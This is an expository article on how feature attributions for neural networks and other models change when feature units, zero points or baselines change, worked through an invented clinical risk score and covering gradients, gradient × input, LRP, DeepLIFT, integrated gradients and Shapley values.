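# How feature attributions for neural networks depend on the units and scales of the features

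## What a feature attribution is, and what happens when a unit changes

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides a model's prediction among the model's inputs. A model here is anything that turns a row of numbers into one number, such as a formula on a hospital form, a set of decision trees or a neural network. The inputs are called features, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel, and the output is the prediction. If the model sorts cases into classes, the number to explain is usually the score of one class. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as f, the input as x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the attribution as a vector of the same length, with one share of credit or blame per feature.

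Lenders can compute such lists to find out which facts led to an application being rejected, and engineers can use them to find out why a network mislabelled a photograph. The numbers describe the model, so if it has a large weight on body temperature, temperature can get a large share even when a patient's illness has nothing to do with fever.

Take an invented risk score for hospital patients:

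f = 0.02 · pressure + 0.5 · creatinine + 0.3 · temperature + constant

Pressure is blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, is given in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Temperature is in degrees Celsius.

| Feature | Unit | Weight | Patient | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | mmHg | 0.02 | 150 | 120 |
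| Creatinine | mg/dL | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Body temperature | °C | 0.3 | 39 | 37 |

The score is far simpler than a neural network, but it has the same form as a neuron in a network's first layer before the neuron applies its nonlinear function. Most of the problems that units cause for attributions already occur with this score.

### The baseline

The last column of the table gives the baseline r, the reference input against which the prediction is compared. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attributions relative to a baseline. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence, and for image recognition they suggest a black image. They also want the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(r), a property they call completeness. For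 the risk score, the attributions therefore explain why this patient scores higher than someone with a pressure of 120, a creatinine of 1.0 and a temperature of 37 °C.

Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices of baseline: all zeros, the population mean, an example from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses the average patient as the baseline to explain predictions of how long people stay free of breast cancer.

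The choice of baseline can change the attributions a great deal. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model of convection with three variables, using first the average state and then an extreme state as the baseline. The explanations differ markedly, and the paper warns that a variable may appear important simply because its value lies furthest from the baseline. In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a counterfactual baseline, roughly the same patient's data without the disease. It finds that attributions get gradually worse as the baseline moves from there towards zeros, but it judges them against an attribution confined to the diseased parts of the data, which favours the counterfactual baseline from the start.

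An all-zero baseline can also represent a different reference state when a unit changes. Zero pressure is the same in every unit, but 0 °C and 0 °F are about 18 Celsius degrees apart, and no living patient has either temperature. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore changes the patient state that the baseline represents.

### Changing the unit and compensating the model

American laboratories usually report creatinine in mg/dL, while many European ones use micromoles per litre. In that unit, the patient's 1.8 becomes about 159. Entering 159 into the formula above would raise the score by nearly 79 points, even though the amount of creatinine in the blood is the same, because the weight of 0.5 is for values in mg/dL. The weight therefore has to be converted along with the measurement.

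A compensated unit change does both. Let T be the rule that converts old readings into new ones, so that x' = T(x), and let T⁻¹ be the rule that converts them back. The adjusted model is

f'(x') = f(T⁻¹(x'))

If T converts readings from the old unit to the new one, the new model f' (the prime marks the new unit, not a derivative) converts each reading back and then applies the old model f. Every prediction stays the same, since f'(T(x)) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))) = f(x). The baseline must also go through T, or the input is compared with a different reference state. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, write the simplest case the same way. They multiply one variable by c, and the new function divides it by c before doing anything else.

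A neural network needs no separate converter, because its first layer can absorb the change. Consider one neuron that computes z = w·x + b from a single feature, with weight w and bias b. Let the new reading be x' = c·x + d. Setting

w' = w/c and b' = b − w·d/c

gives w'·x' + b' = w·x + b, which is the old z. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, derive the case of a pure shift, c = 1, where the weights stay as they are and the bias alone takes up the difference.

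We can check this with the temperature term of the risk score. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so the weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3/1.8, or one sixth, and the constant drops by 0.3 · 32/1.8, or 5.33. The patient's 39 °C is 102.2 °F, and one sixth of 102.2, minus 5.33, is 11.7, the same as 0.3 · 39. With several features, each weight is adjusted separately and the bias changes by the sum of the shifts. Once every first-layer neuron is adjusted this way, the layers above receive the same numbers as before. In a decision tree, it is enough to convert the thresholds. If the change of units is a logarithm, no choice of weight and bias undoes it, so the adjusted model needs an extra step that inverts the logarithm before the first layer. The definition still holds as long as T has an inverse.

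An explanation should stay the same when only the units change. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from physics between transformations that change the objects under study, such as cooling the patient by two degrees, and those that change only the coordinates used to describe them, such as switching to a thermometer with a different scale. The paper calls symmetries that come from the choice of description "passive". They hold by definition, so they need no experimental test. The paper makes its case for the functions that models learn, not for explanations of them, but the argument carries over easily. If the patient, the reference patient and the prediction for every possible patient are all the same, there is nothing for a difference between two explanations to describe.

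Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's attribution stay the same when the feature's unit or zero point changes and the model is adjusted to match. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list this requirement in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates it with a model that takes temperatures in Fahrenheit and is then adjusted to take Celsius.

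The requirement that a number stay the same when a feature's unit changes applies to numbers that someone reads as contributions to a prediction, not to slopes. A slope of 0.3 points per degree Celsius is the same as a slope of one sixth of a point per degree Fahrenheit, and the different numbers will not mislead a reader who sees the units.

Requiring attributions to stay the same when a unit changes is different from requiring implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues define implementation invariance as giving equal attributions to any two networks that have equal outputs for all inputs, whatever their internal wiring. This does not cover a change of unit, because the Celsius model f and the Fahrenheit model f' are different functions of the bare number. Given 39, f returns the score for a fever and f' returns the score for a body close to freezing. Kindermans and colleagues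 therefore propose input invariance as a second axiom.

### Scale types

How freely we can choose T depends on the measurement. A British committee had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure a sensation. To resolve this dispute, Stevens (1946) asked in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

Mass, blood pressure and creatinine are measured on ratio scales. Zero means none of the quantity, and a change of unit can only multiply every value by a positive constant, as in going from kilograms to grams. Ratios stay the same, so an object that is twice as heavy as another in one unit is twice as heavy in every unit.

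Celsius is an interval scale, meaning that its unit and zero point are both set by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales, so a rise of 4 °C is still twice a rise of 2 °C when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

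A pain rating is ordinal, meaning that its scale fixes only the order of the levels. Lunt, Selby and Dixon (2025) use a scale from 1 (no pain) to 5 (very severe pain) in *Describing variability of intensively collected longitudinal ordinal data with latent spline models*, and note that level 2 need not lie halfway between 1 and 3. Recoding the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would lose no information.

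Measuring something with a ruler does not guarantee an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences in the quantity measured. Many clinical trials ask patients to mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long and then treat the millimetres as an interval scale. Kersten, White and Tennant (2014), in *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?*, tested this on 221 people waiting for a hip or knee replacement, who marked the line daily for a week. They fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that places people and questions on one scale with equal intervals. In the middle of the line, a drop of 10 mm came to about 4 mm on that scale, while near the ends small movements of the mark corresponded to large changes on it. The finding depends on accepting that the Rasch scale has truly equal steps and on excluding 15 patients whose answers did not fit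 it, but it is still a good reason not to infer the scale type from the measuring device.

A feature's scale type determines which changes are allowed for that feature, but not how to compare it with another. Two features are called incommensurable when nothing gives a rate for converting between their units, as there is for grams and kilograms but not for mmHg and mg/dL. This is cruder than the word's oldest sense, Euclid's, in which two magnitudes are incommensurable if they are not both whole multiples of some third one, as with the side and the diagonal of a square. Sun and Sundararajan ask that attributions not depend on such "possibly incomparable" units. Their example is a firm's spending on imports, which is the product of an amount of goods, a foreign price and a currency rate.

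One mg/dL of creatinine moves the risk score as far as 25 mmHg of pressure, since 0.5/0.02 is 25. That rate is specific to this score and doesn't follow from the units, so another score could have a different one.

### Re-expressing, retraining and coarsening

People often use "rescaling the features" to mean any one of three different operations, only one of which requires an explanation to stay the same.

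**Re-expressing a fixed model** is the compensated change described above. It converts the data, the baseline and the model to the new unit together, so every prediction stays the same. Any change in an attribution is therefore due only to the choice of unit.

**Retraining on rescaled data** means converting the training data and fitting a new model to them. The new model may not compute the same function as the old one. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of scaling features across 14 learning algorithms and 16 datasets. Random forests and boosted trees performed about equally well under all of them, as expected, since a tree only compares a value with a threshold. The performance of multilayer perceptrons (plain neural networks), logistic regression and support vector machines varied considerably with the scaling.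 The study measured predictive performance and use of computing resources, not attributions. But a network whose accuracy has changed computes a different function, so its attributions may change too.

**Replacing a feature with a coarser one** discards information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) replaced one person's exact age in US census data with the midpoint of one of twelve age bands, keeping the income-prediction model fixed. They computed attributions with SHAP, a popular tool that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Age's attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. The researchers point out that a lender could use this effect to hide age discrimination from an audit.

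A change in attributions caused by grouping ages into bands is not a failure of unit-independence. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studies this effect in KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its values by sampling. With three bands of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 enters the model as 29.2 years old. Patel proves that the resulting explanation is exactly the one the original model would get for a person who really was 29.2, compared with a reference group whose ages had been banded the same way. Banding changes the model's input, though not its parameters, and it can't be reversed, because 29.2 might have been 22 or 40. The banding map T therefore has no inverse, so f(T⁻¹(x')) does not exist. Villar and colleagues include the same condition in their formal definition, in which an invertible map connects two encodings provided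 that each records everything needed to describe the state.

### Where arbitrary scales occur

The units of the inputs are the easiest to see, because a form or a data file usually names them.

The output has a unit too. If a bank switches a predicted loss from dollars to euros, every attribution is multiplied by the same factor. Other changes to the output are nonlinear. A classifier's output may be a probability p or the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the attributions for one need not be proportional to those for the other. Two explanations of the same prediction can also be in different units. Patel's SHAP values are in units of probability, while the values from LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around the case being explained, are slopes per standard deviation of the training data. Patel therefore normalises both lists before comparing their sizes.

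Hidden neurons in a neural network have no specified units. *ElliCE* (2026) shows algebraically that multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged if the neuron uses ReLU, a common function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that this kind of rescaling changes the raw size of the gradient with respect to the weights but does not affect the gradient with respect to the inputs.

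## Calculation: how gradients and gradient × input respond to a new unit

The simplest attribution methods start from the gradient, the list of a model's partial derivatives. The partial derivative for a feature, ∂f/∂x, is the slope of the prediction when only that feature changes. For the risk score, the gradient is the list of weights: 0.02 for pressure, 0.5 for creatinine and 0.3 for temperature. A saliency map uses these slopes, often without their signs, as the attributions. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trace the multiplication to an attempt to sharpen attribution maps. Multiplying by the input also changes how the attributions respond to a new unit.

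### The transformation rules

Take a compensated change of one feature, x' = c·x + d. The adjusted model is f'(x') = f((x' − d)/c), and the chain rule gives

∂f'/∂x' = (1/c) · ∂f/∂x

The factor 1/c is the derivative of the conversion back to the old unit. The shift d is a constant, so it doesn't affect the derivative. The slopes of the other features don't change.

One mg/dL of creatinine is 88.4 µmol/L, so c is 88.4 and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.0057. This moves creatinine from first in the gradient ranking, ahead of temperature and pressure, to last, below pressure's 0.02. The patient and the predictions are the same in both units.

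Gradient × input multiplies the new slope by the new reading:

x' · ∂f'/∂x' = (c·x + d) · (1/c) · ∂f/∂x = x · ∂f/∂x + (d/c) · ∂f/∂x

The first term on the right is the old attribution. The factor c cancels, so creatinine gets 0.9 in either unit. The second term is new, and it is zero only if the two units have the same zero point or the slope is zero. For temperature in Fahrenheit it is 32/1.8 · 0.3, or 5.33, which raises the attribution from 11.7 to 17.0. The switch to Fahrenheit moves these 5.33 points from the model's constant to the temperature.

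The Kelvin scale has degrees of the same size as Celsius but puts its zero at −273.15 °C, so the attribution becomes 93.6. If the zero were at 39 °C instead, the attribution for this patient's temperature would be 0. With the zero at 40 °C, it would be −0.3, as if the fever lowered the risk.

If we multiply the slope by the input's difference from a baseline, and convert the baseline to the new unit too, the result doesn't depend on c or d. The difference in the new unit is (c·x + d) − (c·r + d) = c·(x − r). The shift d cancels in the subtraction, and c cancels against the 1/c in the slope.

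| Scale | Reading | Slope | Gradient × input | Gradient × difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 39 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| Fahrenheit | 102.2 | 0.167 | 17.0 | 0.6 |
| Kelvin | 312.15 | 0.3 | 93.6 | 0.6 |

Pressure, creatinine and temperature get attributions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 in this form, whatever their units. These add up to 1.6, which is how far the patient's score is above the baseline patient's.

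Affine scale invariance requires that an attribution not depend on either the scale factor c or the offset d of a unit change. The gradient depends on c, and gradient × input depends on d. Gradient × (input − baseline) depends on neither, provided the baseline is converted to the new unit.

A nonlinear conversion changes all three. If x' = T(x), the chain rule divides the slope by dT/dx, evaluated at the patient's own value. Suppose a laboratory reports the natural logarithm of creatinine. The slope becomes 0.9 points per unit of the logarithm, and the difference form gives 0.9 · (ln 1.8 − ln 1.0), or 0.53. This is more than the 0.4 points of the score that creatinine exactly accounts for, because the model is curved on the logarithmic scale and its slope at the patient's value is steeper than its average slope between the baseline and the patient.

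| Quantity | New unit, x' = c·x | New zero point, x' = x + d | Nonlinear change, x' = T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1/c times the old value | same | old value divided by dT/dx |
| Gradient × input | same | grows by d times the slope | changes in general |
| Gradient × (input − converted baseline) | same | same | changes in general |

Taking logarithms also makes gradient × input depend on the unit. Since ln(88.4·x) = ln 88.4 + ln x, changing the unit before taking the logarithm shifts the zero point of the resulting feature. The attribution for the logarithm of creatinine is 0.53 if the laboratory measured in mg/dL and 4.56 if it measured in µmol/L.

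### Zero as a hidden baseline

Gradient × input is the difference form with a baseline of zero on each feature's scale. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. For pressure and creatinine, that reference is a patient with no blood pressure and no creatinine, a comparison few clinicians would choose. For temperature, any all-zero baseline depends on the scale, and in kelvin it is a body at absolute zero.

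Gradient × input is still used on tables of mixed features. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which extracts decision rules from clinical data, scores each numeric feature by its absolute slope times its absolute value. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes gradient × input in a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data and converts the absolute attributions into shares that sum to one. For the risk score, this conversion would give temperature a share of 75% in Celsius, 81% in Fahrenheit and 96% in kelvin, compared with 38% in the difference form.

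How much this matters in practice depends on preprocessing. If a pipeline first subtracts each feature's training mean, zero represents the average patient, so gradient × input already multiplies each gradient by the feature's difference from a sensible baseline.

More elaborate methods stay close to this product. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution satisfying three common axioms, including completeness, equals gradient × input plus a remainder that is zero for linear models. With a nonzero baseline, completeness holds only if "input" means the difference from that baseline. For the risk score, the attributions must add up to 1.6 points, but the plain products in Celsius add up to 15.6.

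### LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass a score backwards through a network, using a rule at each neuron to divide the score among the neuron's inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP, a common version of LRP, equals the input times a modified gradient that replaces the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. For ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, so ε-LRP is exactly gradient × input.

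A compensated change of unit doesn't change any neuron's total input, so all these ratios stay the same. Like gradient × input, ε-LRP is therefore unaffected by a new unit but sensitive to a new zero point. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to LRP's use of a zero vector as its reference point. PatternAttribution, a related method, bases its reference point on how the training data vary, so the reference point moves with any constant shift.

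DeepLIFT's Rescale version multiplies the input's difference from an explicit reference by another modified gradient, which uses the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. If the user converts the reference to the new unit, neither c nor d has any effect. If the user moves the zero point but leaves the reference at all zeros, DeepLIFT fails in the same way as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking which differences are of interest. For handwritten digits, they use all zeros, which is the value of the background. For DNA, they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

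They also give an example in which gradient × input gives misleading attributions without any change of unit. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 until x passes 10, and x − 10 after that. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient × input attributes 10.1 to the feature and −10 to the neuron's bias. Just below 10, it attributes 0 to both. At x = 10.1, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero attributes 0.1 to the feature. Moving the zero point would also fix gradient × input here: if we measure x from 10, the bias becomes 0 and the product is 0.1. But a network has many neurons with different thresholds, and no single zero point suits them all.

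These results compare two networks that differ only in their first-layer weights and biases. Other differences between networks that compute the same function can also affect attributions. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as implementation-invariant, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that both methods can give different attributions for two such networks, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite changes. They give a concrete example, so Sarpong and Commey's classification can be right only for restricted kinds of network.

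### Lengths, angles and steepest directions

The length of a gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, has little meaning when the features have different units. For the risk score, the length is 0.58 with creatinine in mg/dL and 0.30 with creatinine in µmol/L. Calculating it means squaring and adding entries in different units, such as points per mmHg, points per mg/dL and points per degree. Adding up absolute values or taking the largest entry is no better. Villar and colleagues object to such sums in general, and by their definition a list of features in mixed units is usually not a vector.

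The angle between two gradients also depends on the units. Suppose a second score uses pressure and creatinine with the same weights but ignores temperature. The angle between the two scores' gradients is 31 degrees with creatinine in mg/dL, which makes the scores look fairly similar, but 86 degrees with creatinine in µmol/L, which makes them look almost unrelated.

The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, but that direction depends on the units of the features. With creatinine in mg/dL, a step along the gradient of the risk score raises creatinine by 1.67 mg/dL for every degree of temperature. With creatinine in µmol/L, the step raises it by 0.019 µmol/L per degree, which is about 0.0002 mg/dL. The two increases differ by a factor of about 7,800, or 88.4 squared, because the slope per µmol/L is 88.4 times smaller than the slope per mg/dL, and 1 µmol/L is itself 88.4 times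 smaller than 1 mg/dL.

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) uses a mountaineer to illustrate the problem. The steepest direction is the one that gains the most height for a step of fixed length, and on a mountain the length of a step is a physical distance along the ground. A walker with an accurate map can find this direction by heading at right angles to the contour lines. On a sheared map of the same mountain, the same rule gives a different route. No such physical distance combines a change in milligrams per decilitre with a change in degrees Celsius.

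What is missing is a metric, a rule for the length of a step that changes several features at once. The simplest kind gives each feature i a yardstick sᵢ, the change that counts as one step:

length² = (Δx₁/s₁)² + … + (Δx_d/s_d)²

The length of the gradient is then the square root of the sum of (sᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ)², and the steepest direction has entries sᵢ² · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Changing a feature's unit multiplies its yardstick sᵢ by c and its slope ∂f/∂xᵢ by 1/c, so the length stays the same. With yardsticks of 10 mmHg, 0.2 mg/dL and 0.5 °C, the products sᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, and the gradient has length 0.27 in either creatinine unit.

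Pressure now ranks first, but creatinine would rank first if its yardstick were 0.5 mg/dL. The yardsticks act as exchange rates between the features, and choosing them requires a reason beyond the units themselves. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, note that classical sensitivity analysis, which ranks features by the size of their slopes, assumes the features are "properly scaled relative to each other". *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) tries to meet this condition by standardising the inputs before taking derivatives, which brings its own assumptions. Surace and colleagues warn that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum removes the units but only replaces one arbitrary constant with another.

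The same geometry applies to training a network, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Ollivier (2013), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, shows that ordinary gradient descent implicitly uses the numerical change in the parameters as its metric, so expressing the parameters differently changes what the network learns from each step. Surace and colleagues use steepest descent to fit the centre and spread of a bell curve, with the spread expressed as a standard deviation, a variance or the reciprocal of the variance. The three versions follow different routes to the same minimum.

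### In defence of the raw gradient

The gradient is still correct after a change of unit, as long as each slope is read with its unit, as in "0.5 points per mg/dL". *Same Function, Different Gradients* makes a similar point about gradients with respect to weights, which are valid derivatives in every coordinate system, although their raw sizes do not establish which components matter.

Statisticians report such slopes as marginal effects. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that if a feature in a linear model rises by one unit, the prediction rises by the slope. A doctor who wants to know how much the score would change if creatinine rose by 0.1 mg/dL needs this slope.

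Ancona and colleagues call such attributions local, and contrast them with global attributions, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. In their example, two investments determine a person's capital in ten years:

capital = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

Both amounts are in the same currency, so it is fair to compare the slopes, 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. The next euro would earn more in x₂. But an investor with twenty times as much money in x₁ as in x₂ gets about two thirds of the capital from x₁, which the slopes alone don't show.

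Comparing slopes can mislead when the features have different units. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) considers a linear model of how often a US Supreme Court justice interrupts an advocate. Two of the variables, the advocate's gender and whether the justice and advocate agree, are binary. Each has only one possible step, so their coefficients can be compared directly. Experience is a quantity, and the paper calls it nonsensical to compare a marginal increase in experience with a change of gender. Recording experience in months instead of years would divide its coefficient by 12.

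A common explanation of saliency maps implicitly relies on the same comparison. Ancona and colleagues describe the features with the largest absolute gradients as those that "can be perturbed the least" for the greatest change in the output. Raising the risk score by 0.1 takes a change of 5 mmHg in pressure, a third of a degree in temperature, or 0.2 mg/dL in creatinine. The creatinine change is the smallest of these numbers in mg/dL, but in µmol/L it is 17.7, the largest.

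Scholbeck and colleagues object to derivatives for a separate reason. On a curved model, the tangent at one point can be far from the prediction a short distance away, so they recommend the forward difference f(x + h) − f(x) instead. This difference does not depend on the unit if the user converts the step h along with the feature. However, they note that h is typically set to 1. For creatinine, that gives a difference of 0.5 in one unit and 0.0057 in the other, so the result again depends on the unit.

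### Why image pixels hide the problem

Much of the early work on saliency explained image classifiers, and the pixels in an image normally all have the same scale. Converting brightness from 0–255 to 0–1 uses the same c for every pixel and multiplies every slope by 255. The ranking, the angles and the steepest direction stay the same, and so does a heatmap whose colours run from the smallest value to the largest. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) treats pixels with large gradients as the important ones, and this comparison doesn't depend on the unit as long as all the pixels share it. If an image held temperature in one channel and density in another, comparisons between the channels would depend on the units chosen for each.

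The zero point is arbitrary even for ordinary photographs. Gradient × input gives an attribution of zero to every black pixel if black is encoded as 0, or to every white pixel if white is, however much the classifier depends on those pixels. Kindermans and colleagues used a shift of this kind to change the heatmaps of handwritten digits.

### From rules to frequencies

The transformation rules hold for any model at any point where it has a derivative, so no experiment is needed to show that a gradient shrinks by a factor of c. They also determine exactly when a ranking changes. In the risk score's gradient, creatinine no longer ranks first once its new unit is more than 1.67 times smaller than mg/dL, and it ranks last once the unit is more than 25 times smaller. The unit that European laboratories use is well over 25 times smaller, so creatinine ranks last in that unit.

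For gradient × input, temperature stays first unless the zero of its scale is above 29 °C. The zeros of Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin are all far below that, so the ranking is the same on all three scales, even though temperature's attribution varies eightfold. Subtracting the training mean would put the zero near 37 °C and move temperature to last place. How often real datasets and common preprocessing cause such changes in ranking has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the chain rule.

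## Proof: the unit-independence axiom behind integrated gradients and Shapley values

Multiplying a feature's slope by its difference from the baseline gives an attribution that does not depend on the feature's unit or zero point. If the model is nonlinear, however, these products need not add up to the change in the prediction. Sun and Sundararajan show this with their example of an importing firm, whose spending is the amount times the foreign price times the currency rate. When the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's slope at the final values by its change attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the rate, which add up to 130.5.

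Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley each give attributions that sum to exactly 86, and those attributions are the same whether the firm measures its goods in kilograms or tonnes.

### Three formulas

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline r to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α·(x − r)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. For the firm, IG attributes 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the currency rate.

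Baseline Shapley uses no slopes. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, notes how much the prediction changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the prediction when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values:

v(S) = f(x_S; r_rest)

With n features, the attribution of feature i is

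BShapᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factor in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Within any one order, the changes add up to f(x) − f(r), so the averages do too.

SHAP in its original, conditional form keeps this formula but defines v(S) without a baseline:

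v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average prediction over everyone in the data who shares the patient's values for the features in S. If S is empty, it is the average over the whole population. Another option is to fill in the missing features from randomly drawn patients, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley. Sarpong and Commey say the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They point out that conditioning on the known features and filling in the others at random generally give different results unless the features are statistically independent.

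### Affine scale invariance

Let T convert one feature to a new unit and zero point, x'ᵢ = c·xᵢ + d with c ≠ 0, and leave the other features alone. A method satisfies affine scale invariance if, for every feature,

attribution(x, r, f) = attribution(T(x), T(r), f∘T⁻¹)

The model on the right is the compensated model, which converts its input with T⁻¹. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that two earlier papers, including the original IG paper, have T instead. With that mistake, a Celsius model that receives 102.2 °F would convert it to Fahrenheit a second time and use 216 °C as the patient's temperature.

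**IG satisfies the axiom.** Because T only stretches and shifts a scale, it maps the straight line from r to x onto the straight line from T(r) to T(x), and the halfway point stays the halfway point. The compensated model therefore evaluates the same patients along the way. For the converted feature, the factors c and 1/c then cancel as they do for a single slope:

c·(xᵢ − rᵢ) · (1/c) · (average slope) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · (average slope)

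The slopes and differences of the other features do not change at all.

**Baseline Shapley also satisfies the axiom.** Each v(S) is the model's prediction for a patient with actual values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest. Converting all these values to new units, and the model to match, leaves every such prediction unchanged. Each feature's attribution is a weighted average of differences between these predictions, so it doesn't change either.

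Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional SHAP also satisfies the axiom. They omit the proof, which is short for a finite dataset. The patients with a temperature of 39 °C are the same ones with a temperature of 102.2 °F, so each conditional average uses the same patients and the same predictions in either unit.

These invariance results assume that the user converts the baseline, or the whole dataset, along with the input. If someone switches the risk score to Fahrenheit but leaves the temperature baseline at 0, IG's attribution for temperature changes as much as gradient × input's does. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that IG averaged over a distribution of baselines keeps the invariance, under the same condition.

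### The origin in cost sharing

Economists studied the same problem long before it arose for neural networks. Several parties order amounts of different goods, a cost function C gives the cost of meeting all the orders together, and a rule divides that cost among the parties. The orders may be measured in litres, tonnes or minutes of telephone time, and no party's share should depend on the choice of units.

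This becomes an attribution problem if the cost function is the model, the orders are the features and zero orders is the baseline. IG then becomes the Aumann–Shapley rule, which is based on an idea Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Baseline Shapley becomes the Shapley–Shubik rule.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect Baseline Shapley to IG by cutting each feature's change into m equal steps and applying the Shapley formula to the steps as if each were a separate feature. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, nearly all random orders of the steps advance the features at about the same pace, so nearly all paths from baseline to input stay close to the straight line. For a smooth function, the result approaches IG.

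Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, worked out which rules survive various combinations of axioms. They considered only rules that are additive (the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares) and satisfy the dummy axiom (a good that never affects the cost gets a share of zero). To these they added four further axioms:

- Scale invariance: shares do not depend on the goods' units.
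- Demand monotonicity: nobody pays less after ordering more.
- Average-cost pricing: if the cost depends only on the total amount ordered, everyone pays the same price per unit.
- Upper bound: a cap on each share in that same case.

| Axioms added to additivity and dummy | Rules they single out |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and average-cost pricing | Aumann–Shapley |
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Averages over orders, including Shapley–Shubik |
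| Demand monotonicity and upper bound | Serial cost sharing |

No other combination of the four is possible, so serial cost sharing cannot be scale invariant, although it satisfies two other sensible axioms. Requiring unit independence can therefore rule out a method that otherwise looks reasonable.

### Where IG and Baseline Shapley disagree

For the importing firm, Baseline Shapley gives the same 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 as IG. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for all inputs and baselines exactly when the function is a sum of terms that are each either a product in which no variable has a power above 1 or a function of one variable. The methods agree here because spending is a single product of that form.

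Beyond such functions, the axioms pull the methods apart. Sundararajan and Najmi restate average-cost pricing for attributions and call it proportionality. If the prediction depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. Their example is

f = (x₁ + x₂)³

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), so there are 216 points to divide. IG gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in the ratio 5:1. For Baseline Shapley, switching x₁ first adds 125 and x₂ then adds 91, while switching x₂ first adds 1 and x₁ then adds 215. The averages are 170 and 46, which are not in the ratio 5:1.

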